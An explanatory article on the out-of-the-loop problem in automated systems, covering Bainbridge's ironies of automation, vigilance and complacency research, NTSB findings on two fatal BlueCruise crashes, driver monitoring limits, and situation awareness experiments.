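# Human intervention, handover and out-of-the-loop failures in automated systems

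## The operator's job in an automated system

Automated systems now do much of the work of flying aircraft, steering ships, running power stations and, increasingly, driving cars. Most still depend on an operator to notice when something goes wrong and take control. The operator is the pilot, driver or control-room worker responsible for the system while it runs. People who take over from automation tend to perform worse than people who were in control all along. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem and have been trying to explain it for more than forty years.

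### From controlling to supervising

The loop in that phrase is a control loop, and a car's cruise control is a familiar example. The controller measures the car's speed, compares it with the speed the driver has set, speeds the car up or slows it down to shrink the difference, and then measures again. Caltech's *Cruise control*, a teaching page for engineering students, gives a simple rule for how much fuel the engine should get:

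fuel = a × (current error) + b × (error added up over time)

The error is the set speed minus the actual speed, and the engineer chooses the constants a and b. On a hill, the sum in the second term keeps growing as long as the car is too slow, so the controller keeps adding fuel until the speed recovers. In Caltech's simulation, the car reached a newly set speed within about five seconds, even when its mass varied by a factor of three.

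Without cruise control, the driver closes this loop by watching the speedometer and adjusting the pedal. When cruise control is on, the driver only picks a speed and watches. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a workshop report for the US National Research Council, called this second role supervisory control. The person sets up a computer, monitors it and occasionally adjusts it, while the computer closes the loop. The experts at the workshop admitted that they were "neophytes" at designing such systems, although industry was already installing them.

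Sheridan, in *Automation*, divided the supervisor's work into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described only two tasks for the operator once the system is running. The operator monitors the automation to see that it is working correctly and, if it is not, takes over or calls someone more experienced.

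A handover is any transfer of control between automation and a person, or between two people. A takeover is a handover in which a person resumes control from automation. To take over well, the person needs situation awareness, which researchers divide into three levels, each building on the one before: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. A driver on a motorway perceives brake lights ahead, understands that the traffic is stopping rather than slowing for a bend, and anticipates that the gap will close within seconds. A driver who has just looked up from a phone may see the brake lights at once but still need time to understand what the traffic is doing and anticipate what will happen next.

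An operator is out of the loop when they no longer act on the system or follow what it does closely enough to control it. For driving, Merat (2019) defined the term by the driver's physical control of the car and how closely they monitor the situation. A driver who steers and watches is in the loop, one who only watches is "on the loop", and one who does neither is out of the loop.

### Level 2 and Level 3 driving

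A driver's job in an automated car depends on exactly how the work is divided between them. The engineering body SAE International (2021) grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, or partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise constantly and step in whenever safety requires it. The driver must be ready to do so "with or without warning", according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of automation*, and is therefore responsible for noticing trouble.

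At Level 3, or conditional automation, the driver may stop watching the road but must drive when the system issues a takeover request. The standard's earlier edition (SAE International, 2016) specifies that a Level 3 system can keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. At Level 4 and above, the car must be able to reach a safe state without human help.

A Level 2 driver has both of Bainbridge's tasks, monitoring the system and taking over from it. A Level 3 driver only has to take over, but may have to start doing so without knowing what is on the road.

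Carmakers disagree about whether Level 3 is worth selling. BMW introduced it on the 7 Series in March 2024 as a 6,000-euro option that let drivers turn to other activities at up to 60 km/h on motorways with physically separated lanes. heise online's *Autonomous Driving* reported in February 2026 that BMW was dropping the option from that spring's facelift, citing limited customer benefit and weak demand. Mercedes had already retreated, and electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) attributed both decisions to expensive technology with few uses. Other companies are pursuing Level 3. Volkswagen has started tests in Hefei, China, and is aiming for deliveries in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). General Motors plans an "eyes-off" system, first on an updated 2028 Cadillac (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous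 Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*).

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Her five-page paper argues from other people's studies and her knowledge of control rooms, and reports no experiment of her own. She called its conclusions ironies because automation produced the opposite of what its designers expected.

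In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge identified two problems with designers trying to remove operators because they consider them unreliable. First, designers also make mistakes, and these can be a major source of trouble once a plant is running. Second, a designer who automates everything they know how to automate leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks, and may have given little thought to helping anyone perform them.

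Taking over is one of those tasks, and it requires skill. Experienced process operators move a plant smoothly from one output level to another with few adjustments. Beginners repeatedly overshoot, so the output swings around the target. Bainbridge wrote that physical skills fade without use, especially the fine judgement of how much to adjust and when. An expert who has spent years monitoring may therefore have become a beginner again. They have to wait to see what each action does, and cannot easily tell whether an odd response comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. A plant that needs someone to take over probably also needs unusual handling, which takes more skill than average.

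An accident aboard the cruise ship Crown Princess came close to this description. The captain and a senior officer had entered the wrong sea conditions into the ship's automated navigation system. When the ship began to wander, they widened the system's steering limit to silence the alarms, then left the bridge. The second mate, who didn't know about these settings, saw the turns growing, switched the system off and steered by hand. His corrections made the swings larger. The ship heeled over to 24 degrees, and 298 of the 4,454 people aboard were injured. Barry Strauch, who took part in the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation, compared the accident with Bainbridge's text in *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 review that borrows her title. The match is not perfect, because the mate's trouble came at least as much from missing information as from a lack of steering practice.

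Bainbridge argued that knowledge, like skill, depends on practice. People quickly recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Classroom teaching without practice leaves them with facts they barely understand and soon forget. She suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

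Even an operator with perfect skill and knowledge needs to know what the plant is doing now. Bainbridge describes a working picture that includes current readings along with the predictions and decisions the operator has already made about the process, which will shape what they do next. This picture takes time to build, and manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over from automation in a hurry doesn't have this time and must act on minimal information.

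Bainbridge thought operators could not rely on monitoring to keep their picture of the system up to date. She cited vigilance experiments, which test how long people can keep watch, and wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. The system therefore needs automatic alarms, and somebody has to notice when those fail. Making operators keep a written log does not help much, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

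Automation can also hide the faults the operator is watching for. If a brake starts to drag on a car with cruise control, the controller adds fuel and the speedometer reads the same as before. Bainbridge warned that a controller that compensates in this way can conceal a failure until the failure is beyond control. Strauch describes a Boeing 747 bound for San Francisco that lost power in one of its four engines at 41,000 feet. The autopilot held the course by steering increasingly hard against the uneven thrust. When it reached its limit, it sounded an alert and disconnected, and the aircraft fell into a spiralling dive before the pilots recovered and landed it. The investigators rightly faulted the captain for failing to monitor the instruments properly, but the autopilot had also masked the effect of the power loss.

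Engineers install a computer to make certain decisions because it can weigh more factors, by more exact criteria, faster than a person can. Even an attentive operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the engineers automated the decision because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should prevail when the two disagree. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task". To make it possible, the computer would have to run more slowly and use methods a person can follow, which would make it less efficient.

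Bainbridge suggested keeping operators in practice by giving them hands-on control for a short period in each shift or, if a plant's managers would not take that idea seriously, time on a simulator. However, a simulator can only reproduce faults that someone has foreseen. Written procedures have the same limit, so operators have to work out for themselves how to handle unforeseen faults. Bainbridge found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence. Operators get practice during ordinary work when their plant raises frequent alarms but not when it almost never fails, so the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

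### When not to rely on a person

Bainbridge did not oppose automation. She cited a comparison in which people did better by hand when they had a single loop to control, but better with an autopilot in a cockpit simulator, where they had more to do. She also thought that whether a person should be the fallback depends on how much it costs to stop the process and how fast a failure develops.

| Situation | Bainbridge's recommendation |
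|---|---|
| Shutting down is simple and cheap | The automation shuts the process down |
| The process can be left for several minutes | The operator can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand |
| There is less time, but more than a few seconds | The operator buys time with responses practised often on a realistic simulator, and the automation performs any actions that will not fit |
| The failure unfolds within a few seconds, without warning | The automation responds alone, whatever that costs |

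Her example for the last row was a pressurised water nuclear reactor. Even an operator who had been in control throughout could not cope with a failure that sudden, because it would come without warning. She wrote that engineers should not build the plant if they cannot build a reliable automatic response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. An aircraft in flight poses a different problem because it cannot easily stop, so someone or something has to stabilise it.

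A Level 3 car that gives its driver several seconds to take over seems to belong in the third row. For that row, Bainbridge required frequent practice on a good simulator, which ordinary drivers do not get.

### What Strauch found unresolved

Strauch revisited these arguments more than three decades later and concluded that the problems remained. His strongest evidence is three accidents in which airline crews made the same mistake during a landing approach: they believed that the autothrottle, which controls engine power, was maintaining their airspeed, and did not check their speed adequately. In New York in 1984, a DC-10 touched down about 30 knots too fast and ran off the runway. Near Amsterdam in 2009, a Boeing 737 slowed from the selected 144 knots to 107 and crashed, killing nine people. In San Francisco in 2013, a Boeing 777 came in too slowly and hit the edge of the runway, killing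 three people. Aviation accidents are investigated thoroughly and the findings are circulated worldwide, so ignorance of the earlier cases is unlikely to explain the repetition.

Strauch laid much of the blame on training. Designers keep adding functions, while airlines have little financial reason to train pilots beyond what regulators require. He cited a 2013 finding by the US Federal Aviation Administration that pilots often teach themselves to use the automation during ordinary flights. Bainbridge had proposed occasional flying by hand as a remedy thirty years earlier, but the airline in the San Francisco crash discouraged even that.

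Strauch also reported that accidents had become rarer in aviation, refineries and nuclear power. In 1983, two or three major airline accidents a year were common in the United States; when he wrote, the country's last fatal airliner crash had been the one in San Francisco. He credited better procedures, training and equipment, including automatic warnings of nearby terrain and conflicting traffic. Accident reports leave out successful takeovers, so his cases can show how takeovers fail but not how often. He did not expect the ironies to disappear, because nobody can promise a system free of faults and he thought the public would keep demanding a human operator as long as that was true.

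### How a takeover can fail

A takeover can fail for several reasons, and they need different remedies. A louder alarm may rouse an operator who has stopped watching a reliable machine, but it will not help one who is watching and has lost track of what the machine is doing. Another operator may understand the problem but lack the practised skill to deal with it, or have the skill but too little time to use it. Sometimes the equipment is at fault, because the displays hide what the automation is doing or the controls make it hard to intervene. A takeover can also fail because of earlier decisions by operators about how far to rely on the automation, or by designers and employers about what to automate.

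## Why people stop watching reliable automation

During the Second World War, British aircrews used radar to hunt for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay. Observers watched a screen through long flights for the small blips that could indicate a submarine. They missed more blips as the watch went on, even though they were well trained and had every reason to try hard. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. His experiments began the laboratory study of vigilance, the ability to stay alert for a rare signal over a long period.

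### How attention declines

In Mackworth's Clock Test, a simulated radar display, a pointer moved round a blank dial in equal steps, and the observer had to report its rare double steps. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter in a book on the work of tank crews, reports that accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half-hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. Other researchers have since found the same decline in many watching and listening tasks. It is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of the loss in the first 15. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attending to an uneventful display rests on experiments of this kind.

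People may miss a signal because they cannot tell it from the background, or because they have become more reluctant to report one. Researchers separate these explanations by counting false alarms as well as correct detections. When observers become more cautious, both counts fall, as they do in many vigilance experiments. According to the chapter, observers learn during the session how rare the signals are, and then want stronger evidence before they respond. Perception itself seems to get worse only in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals or signals amid a rapid stream of other events.

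Observers' expectations also depend on their earlier experience. People are better at detecting signals when signals are frequent, and those who have practised with frequent signals stay better at it after signals become rare. An operator who watches reliable automation gets the opposite training, because they find nothing wrong almost every time they check.

Unlike most operators, Mackworth's observers had nothing to do but watch. When the psychologist J. A. Adams and his colleagues had people watch between 6 and 36 sources of signals for several hours, performance hardly declined, though people missed signals throughout. Pilots and drivers also have other tasks, and may neglect the automation because they are busy, even if their alertness has not faded.

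### The 1993 complacency experiment

Aviation safety specialists already called this neglect complacency. NASA's incident-reporting system defined it as self-satisfaction that may lead to poor vigilance, "based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". In practice, complacency means checking automation less than its risk of failure warrants. Researchers dispute whether the concept explains anything. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence of its effect on performance, from tests of 40 people in two experiments. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already briefly reported an experiment with the same design on 24 adults.

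Each participant did three tasks side by side in a simple flight simulation on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window, and they kept the fuel in two main tanks at a set level by pumping it from supply tanks with pumps that occasionally stopped working. The third task was to watch four temperature and pressure gauges, and the computer did most of it. When a pointer moved away from its normal position, the computer was supposed to show a red warning light and correct the fault within four seconds. Sometimes it missed a fault and the green "OK" light stayed on. The participant had ten seconds from the start of the fault to spot the pointer and press a key.

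Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. For one group, the computer's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 faults (87.5 per cent) for half of these people and 9 (about 56 per cent) for the other half. For a second group, its reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Everyone completed four half-hour sessions. The experimenters told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel, but warned them that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch any faults it missed.

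In the first ten minutes, the groups did not differ significantly. In every later ten-minute block, the people with variable automation detected significantly more of the computer's failures. Their detection rate rose above 80 per cent after the fourth block, while the rate for people with constant automation stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the automation off, and participants had to find every fault themselves. The constant group then improved, but still detected fewer faults than the variable group.

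Both groups had detected faults well during practice, when they did all three tasks by hand. The 1993 paper also reports that when watching the gauges was the only task, people detected the failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. Participants could therefore see the faults, but they missed them when they had other work to do and the automation's reliability stayed constant.

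Parasuraman and colleagues explained this with an idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer. People form a view of a device when they first encounter it, and they stop revising that view if the device keeps behaving the same way. Automation whose reliability keeps changing gives them a reason to keep checking.

People whose computer missed nearly half of the faults had seven failures to catch every ten minutes, against two for those with the better computer, yet they did not detect a significantly larger share. This result fits least well with the usual view that people stop watching automation because it is reliable. If it is right, people stop watching automation that is consistent, even when it is consistently poor. The evidence is thin, because the experimenters divided 24 people into four groups and could easily have missed a moderate difference. Even the better computer was far less reliable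 than an airline would accept. The researchers suspected that complacency would matter at reliabilities of 99 per cent and above, but they did not test this.

### Moray's objection

Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how operators divide their attention, objected to calling operators complacent when they stop watching reliable automation. An operator with several things to watch ought to look less often at the ones that rarely go wrong. Even an ideal monitor will then miss some failures, so a missed failure does not prove that anybody was careless. In a 2000 paper, Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" (quoted in *Complacency*, an article on the website of the aviation consultancy Aerossurance).

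A small calculation shows how the argument works. Looking at the automation takes time from other work, so a look is worthwhile only if

(chance that the look catches a failure) × (loss it prevents) > (cost of looking)

Suppose that each look at a machine's display takes the operator away from 1 unit of other work, and that a missed failure does 1,000 units of damage. If one look in 100 catches a failure, each look prevents 10 units of damage on average, so the operator should keep looking. Now suppose engineers improve the machine until only one look in 10,000 catches a failure. Each look then prevents only 0.1 units of damage on average but still loses 1 unit of work, so a sensible operator stops looking and misses the failure when it comes. An investigator later sees that the operator neglected the display, but has no record of the thousands of looks that would have found nothing.

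Whether a look is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed failure would do. If that harm is a million units, the same one-in-10,000 chance makes each look worth 100 units, so the operator should look every time. Moray's argument is strongest where missed failures do little harm or the operator has a lot of other useful work, and much weaker where one missed failure can kill somebody.

Each fault in the 1993 experiment lasted ten seconds, so someone who looked at the gauges every 20 seconds would catch only half of the computer's failures, and might still be dividing their attention well among the three tasks. A low detection rate is evidence of complacency only if people looked less often than they should have, and judging that requires a standard for how often they should look.

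*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tried to set a standard for how often people should check automation. Its model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a multi-task flight simulation and finds the one with the lowest penalty. The best rate of checking was the same however reliable the automation was. By this standard, people in earlier data who had constant, highly reliable automation checked less efficiently than they could have, which supports the charge of complacency. But their checking became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less efficient.

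Moray's account also has trouble explaining the 1992 data. If people had correctly judged how often checking was worthwhile, those with the less reliable computer would have checked more, because each check was several times more likely to catch a failure. Their detection rate does not suggest that they did. The constant and variable groups also met the same number of failures on average, but only the variable group caught most of them. Participants seem to have responded to how predictable the automation was, which neither a simple loss of alertness nor a correct calculation of risk would explain.

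### Two fatal crashes with BlueCruise

A driver has more reason to keep watching than a laboratory participant, because glancing at the road takes almost no effort and missing a hazard can be fatal. Yet the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated two crashes from early 2024 in which drivers failed to look, or looked without responding. Each was driving a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E with BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped motorways but requires them to watch the road. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) is unusually detailed about attention because the cars had recorded the direction of their drivers' gaze.

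The first crash happened in San Antonio, Texas, on the evening of 24 February 2024. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph in the centre lane of a motorway with a 70 mph limit when it hit a stationary Honda, killing the Honda's driver. Neither the Ford's driver nor the car braked or steered before the impact. The road was straight and lit, and at that speed the Honda had been in view for about 12 seconds. Another driver had approached the Honda shortly before and changed lanes in time.

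The Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station on the central screen. The car warned him to look at the road 29 seconds before the crash and again 8 seconds before it. In the last five seconds, his gaze moved as follows:

| Where he looked | For how long |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Central screen | 1.6 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Central screen | 1.0 second |
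| Road | 0.2 seconds |

He looked at the road three times in the five seconds, for a total of one second. The NTSB estimated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. He told the police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

The car did not respond either, partly because of a deliberate design choice. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow down for an object that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford told investigators it chose this because sensors can mistake a distant sign or bridge for a stationary car, and needless sudden braking endangers the traffic behind. The separate emergency braking system can act on stationary vehicles at any speed, but only when the camera and radar together identify one with high confidence. Ford said it did not expect current systems of this kind to reach that confidence at high speed and at night, and that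 its handling of false detections was consistent with the rest of the industry.

Ford's explanation is reasonable as engineering, but the design makes the driver's attention more important. Stationary vehicles on fast roads are rare, and this cruise control was designed to ignore them. The owner's manual warned that the cruise control was not a collision avoidance system but did not mention the 65 mph threshold. In Moray's terms, a driver could conclude from thousands of uneventful miles that a failure was very unlikely, without knowing about the one situation in which it was almost certain. The NTSB nevertheless found that the driver understood the system's limitations, and attributed his inattention to overreliance and complacency.

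The second crash happened in Philadelphia eight days later, shortly after 3 a.m. A driver had stopped in the left lane of a motorway to help someone whose car had broken down. Another Mach-E hit the rear car at 72.4 mph, and both stranded drivers died. Again, neither the Mach-E's driver nor the car itself braked or steered. The car's combined camera and radar system first registered the stationary car 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of zero, when emergency braking required five.

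This driver's inattention is harder to blame on automation, because she was also drunk and speeding. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment, and cannabis may have impaired her further. The speed limit in the roadworks was 45 mph. At her speed, the stationary car was in view for about five seconds at most, and possibly less because a car in front of her had swerved around it, compared with nearly eight seconds at 45 mph. BlueCruise held the higher speed because Ford let drivers use it without the car's speed-limit assistant, which in any case allowed speeds up to 20 mph over the limit. The investigators listed this as a contributing cause.

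They also blamed misuse of the automation, which means relying on it more than is warranted. Their main evidence was a warning the driver received 26 seconds before the crash and an image of her apparently holding a phone. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from San Antonio, because an impaired driver with a phone might have hit the same car without any automation.

Two crashes are too few to show how often drivers stop watching. Ford reported 35 crashes, three of them fatal, under the US road safety regulator's rules for Level 2 systems between July 2021 and December 2025, but the NTSB considers the national database incomplete. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from a message the driver had posted on an owners' forum.

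### How the car judged that its drivers were attentive

Both cars had a driver monitoring system meant to prevent this kind of inattention. A camera on top of the steering column tracks the driver's eyes and head, and software assigns the gaze to a zone such as the windscreen, the central screen, a side window or the footwell. Ford's system treats the driver as attentive only when they are looking at the windscreen. If they look elsewhere for five continuous seconds, the car gives a warning, which for most zones is a message and a chime together. If they are looking at the instrument display, the chime comes three seconds after the message. If the driver still does not look up, the warnings become more urgent, and the car eventually slows to about 6 mph or stops.

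The five-second limit was weak because any look at the windscreen lasting at least 0.2 seconds usually reset the timer. In principle, a driver could repeatedly look at a screen for almost five seconds and glance up for 0.2, looking away about 96 per cent of the time without a warning. In the last five seconds, none of the San Antonio driver's glances at the screen came near the limit, and the software classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

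A glance that short is not enough to understand a road. Some laboratory studies found that people can spot an obvious hazard in less than half a second of driving video, but half the scenes in those tests contained one. When Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), whose work the NTSB cites, put hazards in only 1 per cent of scenes, viewers missed 57 per cent of them. The same effect of expectation appears in vigilance research, and a driver on a quiet motorway at night expects hazards to be even rarer.

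Looking away also slows the response afterwards. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens (2007), a hazard appeared just after drivers had looked back at the road. Those who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds responded in 1.5 seconds on average and did not crash, while those who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took 2 seconds on average and crashed more often. These drivers were steering for themselves, so the study does not measure any further delay from automation.

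In Philadelphia, the monitoring failed for a different reason. The system recorded the driver's gaze as on the windscreen throughout the five seconds before impact. An image from the same camera, taken two seconds before impact, shows her facing forward with her eyes open, holding a dark object with a straight edge in her left hand, apparently a phone resting at the top of the steering wheel. The camera points at the driver's face from the steering column, so it does not capture the space between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. It measures eye direction, and a phone in that position lies in almost the same direction as the road.

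Investigators tested this by seating another person in the same posture in a similar car. When he looked at a phone held at the top of the wheel, upright or sideways, the system consistently classified his gaze as "Front Windshield". It correctly classified a look at the dashboard just below the windscreen as off the road, so it was not generally inaccurate. Investigators could not establish what the driver in the crash had been doing on her phone because they never had access to it. She was also drunk, which the camera was not designed to recognise.

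### Whether stricter monitoring would help

Other organisations already set stricter tests. Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars safety ratings, requires the following for its best scores:

| | Ford's system in the two crashes | Euro NCAP's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Warning after 5 seconds | Warning after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted together | Detected when they add up to 10 seconds within 30 |
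| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds, for repeated short looks |
| Phone at the top of the wheel | Classed as looking at the road | Detected in specified positions |

The San Antonio driver's 14 to 20 seconds of looking away would have exceeded the ten-second limit, unless he had reset the count by looking at the road for a full two seconds. A system that met the requirement would probably have detected the pattern before the crash. It is less certain that he would have responded by putting the screen aside.

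The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. The United States has no equivalent performance standard, though its road safety regulator presented early research towards one in November 2025. The NTSB called the need for a standard urgent. It also recommended that Ford change its system in new vehicles to count repeated short distractions and to tell whether the driver is looking at the road or at an object held in front of it. It said Ford's system improved on older designs, which checked only whether the driver was applying force to the steering wheel. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body that rates these systems, tests whether drivers can fool such checks by attaching a weight to the wheel.

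Studies of ordinary driving give some reason to doubt how much warnings can achieve. According to the NTSB, numerous studies across several carmakers' systems have found that drivers do more unrelated things, including using phones and built-in screens, when Level 2 automation is on than when they drive themselves. Their longest glances away from the road also get longer. Some of the difference may be due to who switches the automation on and where, since drivers tend to choose easier conditions for it. Cameras also measure only where the eyes are pointing, so they may not detect that a driver looking straight ahead has stopped paying attention.

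The warnings did affect the San Antonio driver. He must have looked back at the road after the second warning, because it had stopped by the time the last five seconds began. By then, though, he was looking at the screen again.

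## How operators lose track of the situation

A stricter monitoring system might have made the San Antonio driver look at the road for longer, but he would still have had to understand that the Honda was stationary and realise that his own car was not going to brake. Perceiving a hazard is only the first of the three levels of situation awareness. In repeated tests, many people who were watching an automated system still acted late or not at all.

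### Choosing a route or watching the computer choose

Mica Endsley, who introduced the three-level account of situation awareness, published one of the best-known experiments on this problem with Esin Kiris in 1995. Participants did a car navigation task in which they had to choose between routes. An expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules to a problem, gave them different amounts of help:

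| Arrangement | What the person did |
|---|---|
| Manual | Chose without help |
| Decision support | Chose after seeing the system's recommendation |
| Automation by consent | Approved the system's choice before it took effect |
| Automation with a veto | Could stop the system's choice from taking effect |
| Full automation | Watched |

The expert system then failed, and participants had to choose for themselves. Endsley and Kiris timed these decisions. They also tested situation awareness with questions about the basic facts of the task and questions about what those facts meant for the choice.

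Automation lowered people's awareness, and lower awareness was associated with slower decisions after the automation failed. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. They mainly lost understanding. People who had watched the system choose could report the basic facts about as well as people who had chosen by hand, but they understood less of what the facts implied.

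Endsley and Kiris concluded that operators most likely lost track of the situation because they shifted from active to passive processing. Someone choosing a route has to compare the options and work out what a delay on one of them would mean, while someone watching the system choose can read the same figures without doing any of this. Many drivers have had a similar experience with satellite navigation, following every instruction across an unfamiliar town and then being unable to find their own way back.

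The design rules out some rival explanations fairly well. Everyone saw the same information, so poorer displays cannot account for the difference. A laboratory session is too short for an established skill to fade. If people had stopped looking, they should also have done worse on the basic facts, but they did not.

Passive processing is inferred by ruling out other explanations, because nobody measured the processing itself. People who have just been choosing routes by hand have also had recent practice, which could speed up their next decision regardless of how well they understand it. Passive processing is also hard to distinguish from mild inattention, in which people read the figures but don't think about them. And choosing a route slowly is very different from missing an emergency. The experiment shows that people can watch competently and understand less, but not how often that causes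 accidents.

### Stopping the simulation to ask questions

The standard way to test awareness directly is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The researcher stops a simulation at an unpredictable moment, blanks the displays and asks the participant questions. In a driving simulator, the questions might be how many vehicles are ahead, whether the gap to the nearest one is shrinking, and which one is about to change lane. The researcher scores the answers against the simulator's record and then restarts the task. This avoids relying on people's ratings of their own awareness, which can be wrong because someone who has missed an important fact does not know they have missed it.

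Willems and Heiney (2002), in *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment*, used the technique on 16 working American air traffic controllers. The controllers handled light and heavy simulated traffic with paper flight strips, with electronic strips that flagged conflicts between aircraft, or with a fuller tool that also let them try out solutions. When the simulation stopped, they answered questions about matters such as aircraft types, headings, separation and whether aircraft were following their clearances. The researchers also timed the controllers' answers to questions about a replica of the radar picture, collected their self-ratings, and had an expert watch them work.

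More automation lowered awareness overall, but unevenly. In one comparison, awareness was lowest with the intermediate tools, while other measures showed a loss with the full set. As automation increased, the controller who assisted at the radar position looked less at the radar and more at the new tool. Lower awareness did not mean worse work while the tools were available. Wherever the expert observers saw a difference in how well people controlled the traffic, they favoured the more automated conditions. The study compared tools, traffic and positions, but did not show how the same controllers would have coped if the tools had failed.

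One of the questions was about letters in the aircraft's callsigns, which shows a limit of the method. A controller can read a callsign off the screen and may have no reason to memorise it. With the screen blank, a controller who knows exactly where to look can score the same as one who has lost track. Timing answers while the information is still visible, as Willems and Heiney did with their replica, reduces this problem but adds a task to the operator's work. Stopping the simulation can also lead participants to study the facts they expect to be asked about. And the researcher has to decide in advance which facts matter, which is difficult when the purpose is to learn how people cope with something nobody foresaw.

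Researchers still use SAGAT, often alongside physical measurements. The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory combined it with eye tracking, pupil measurements and heart recordings in a study of 24 aviators using automation that adjusted to their workload.

### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

Some of the clearest evidence that drivers can watch the road and still fail to intervene comes from Volvo's researchers. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reported three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2020) analysed the reactions of the 76 drivers in two of those experiments moment by moment.

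Each of the 76 drivers supervised an automated Volvo for half an hour on a rural test track near Gothenburg, following another car at up to 70 km/h. The automation was a "Wizard of Oz" simulation, in which a person does the work that participants think the machine is doing, and a safety driver sat in the back seat. Before setting off, 60 of the drivers had classroom training on the system's limits and the other 16 had written instructions. The researchers told all of them to supervise continuously and gave examples of situations the car could not handle, including objects in the lane. Drivers who looked away for too long or too often got reminders. Thirty of them also had to keep their hands on the wheel and got a reminder if they let go for five seconds.

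Then the Volvo came over a crest towards a stationary object, either an inflatable car or a rubbish bag. The object was visible about 11 seconds ahead, and then the car in front hid it again. About three seconds before the Volvo would reach the object, the car in front swerved out of the lane. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning.

| Drivers who hit the object | Inflatable car | Rubbish bag | Total |
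|---|---|---|---|
| Hands on the wheel required | 5 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 9 of 30 |
| Not required | 3 of 15 | 9 of 31 | 12 of 46 |
| All | 8 of 30 | 13 of 46 | 21 of 76 |

All 21 drivers were looking at the object when they crashed. About a third never put their hands on the wheel, nearly half never steered, and none braked. The hands-on rule had no visible effect on the share of drivers who crashed or on when drivers began to steer. The groups were so small that the comparison could have missed a moderate benefit, and Pipkorn and colleagues noted that holding the wheel might help in other emergencies, such as when the car suddenly steers the wrong way.

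Afterwards, drivers rated how far they had trusted the automation to deal with the object. Of the 46 with high trust, 21 crashed, compared with none of the 26 with low trust. Both groups first showed surprise roughly 7.5 seconds before reaching the object, but the typical low-trust driver began to steer 1.9 seconds before reaching it and the typical high-trust driver only 1.1 seconds before. At 70 km/h, the car travels about 16 metres in that extra 0.8 seconds.

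Victor and colleagues explained the crashes by a mismatch between what drivers expected of the car and what it could do. Of the drivers who crashed, 95 per cent said afterwards that they had expected the automation to act, although the researchers had told them otherwise. Pipkorn and colleagues suggested how this expectation could delay a driver's response. An object's image grows as the car approaches it, and a driver in control brakes or steers when it grows faster than it should. A driver who expects the car to brake will tolerate more growth, because the image would also grow just before the automation braked. By the time the driver realises that the car is not braking, there may not be enough room left to avoid a crash.

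The drivers had perceived the object, so their mistake was about the automation. Endsley's *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (2018) lists what a supervisor has to know about an automated system at any moment: whether it is working, getting good data and operating within the conditions it was programmed for, and whether its actions will achieve what the supervisor wants. The Volvo was working as designed but had met something it was not designed to handle. A classroom lesson half an hour earlier had not been enough for the drivers to recognise this on the road.

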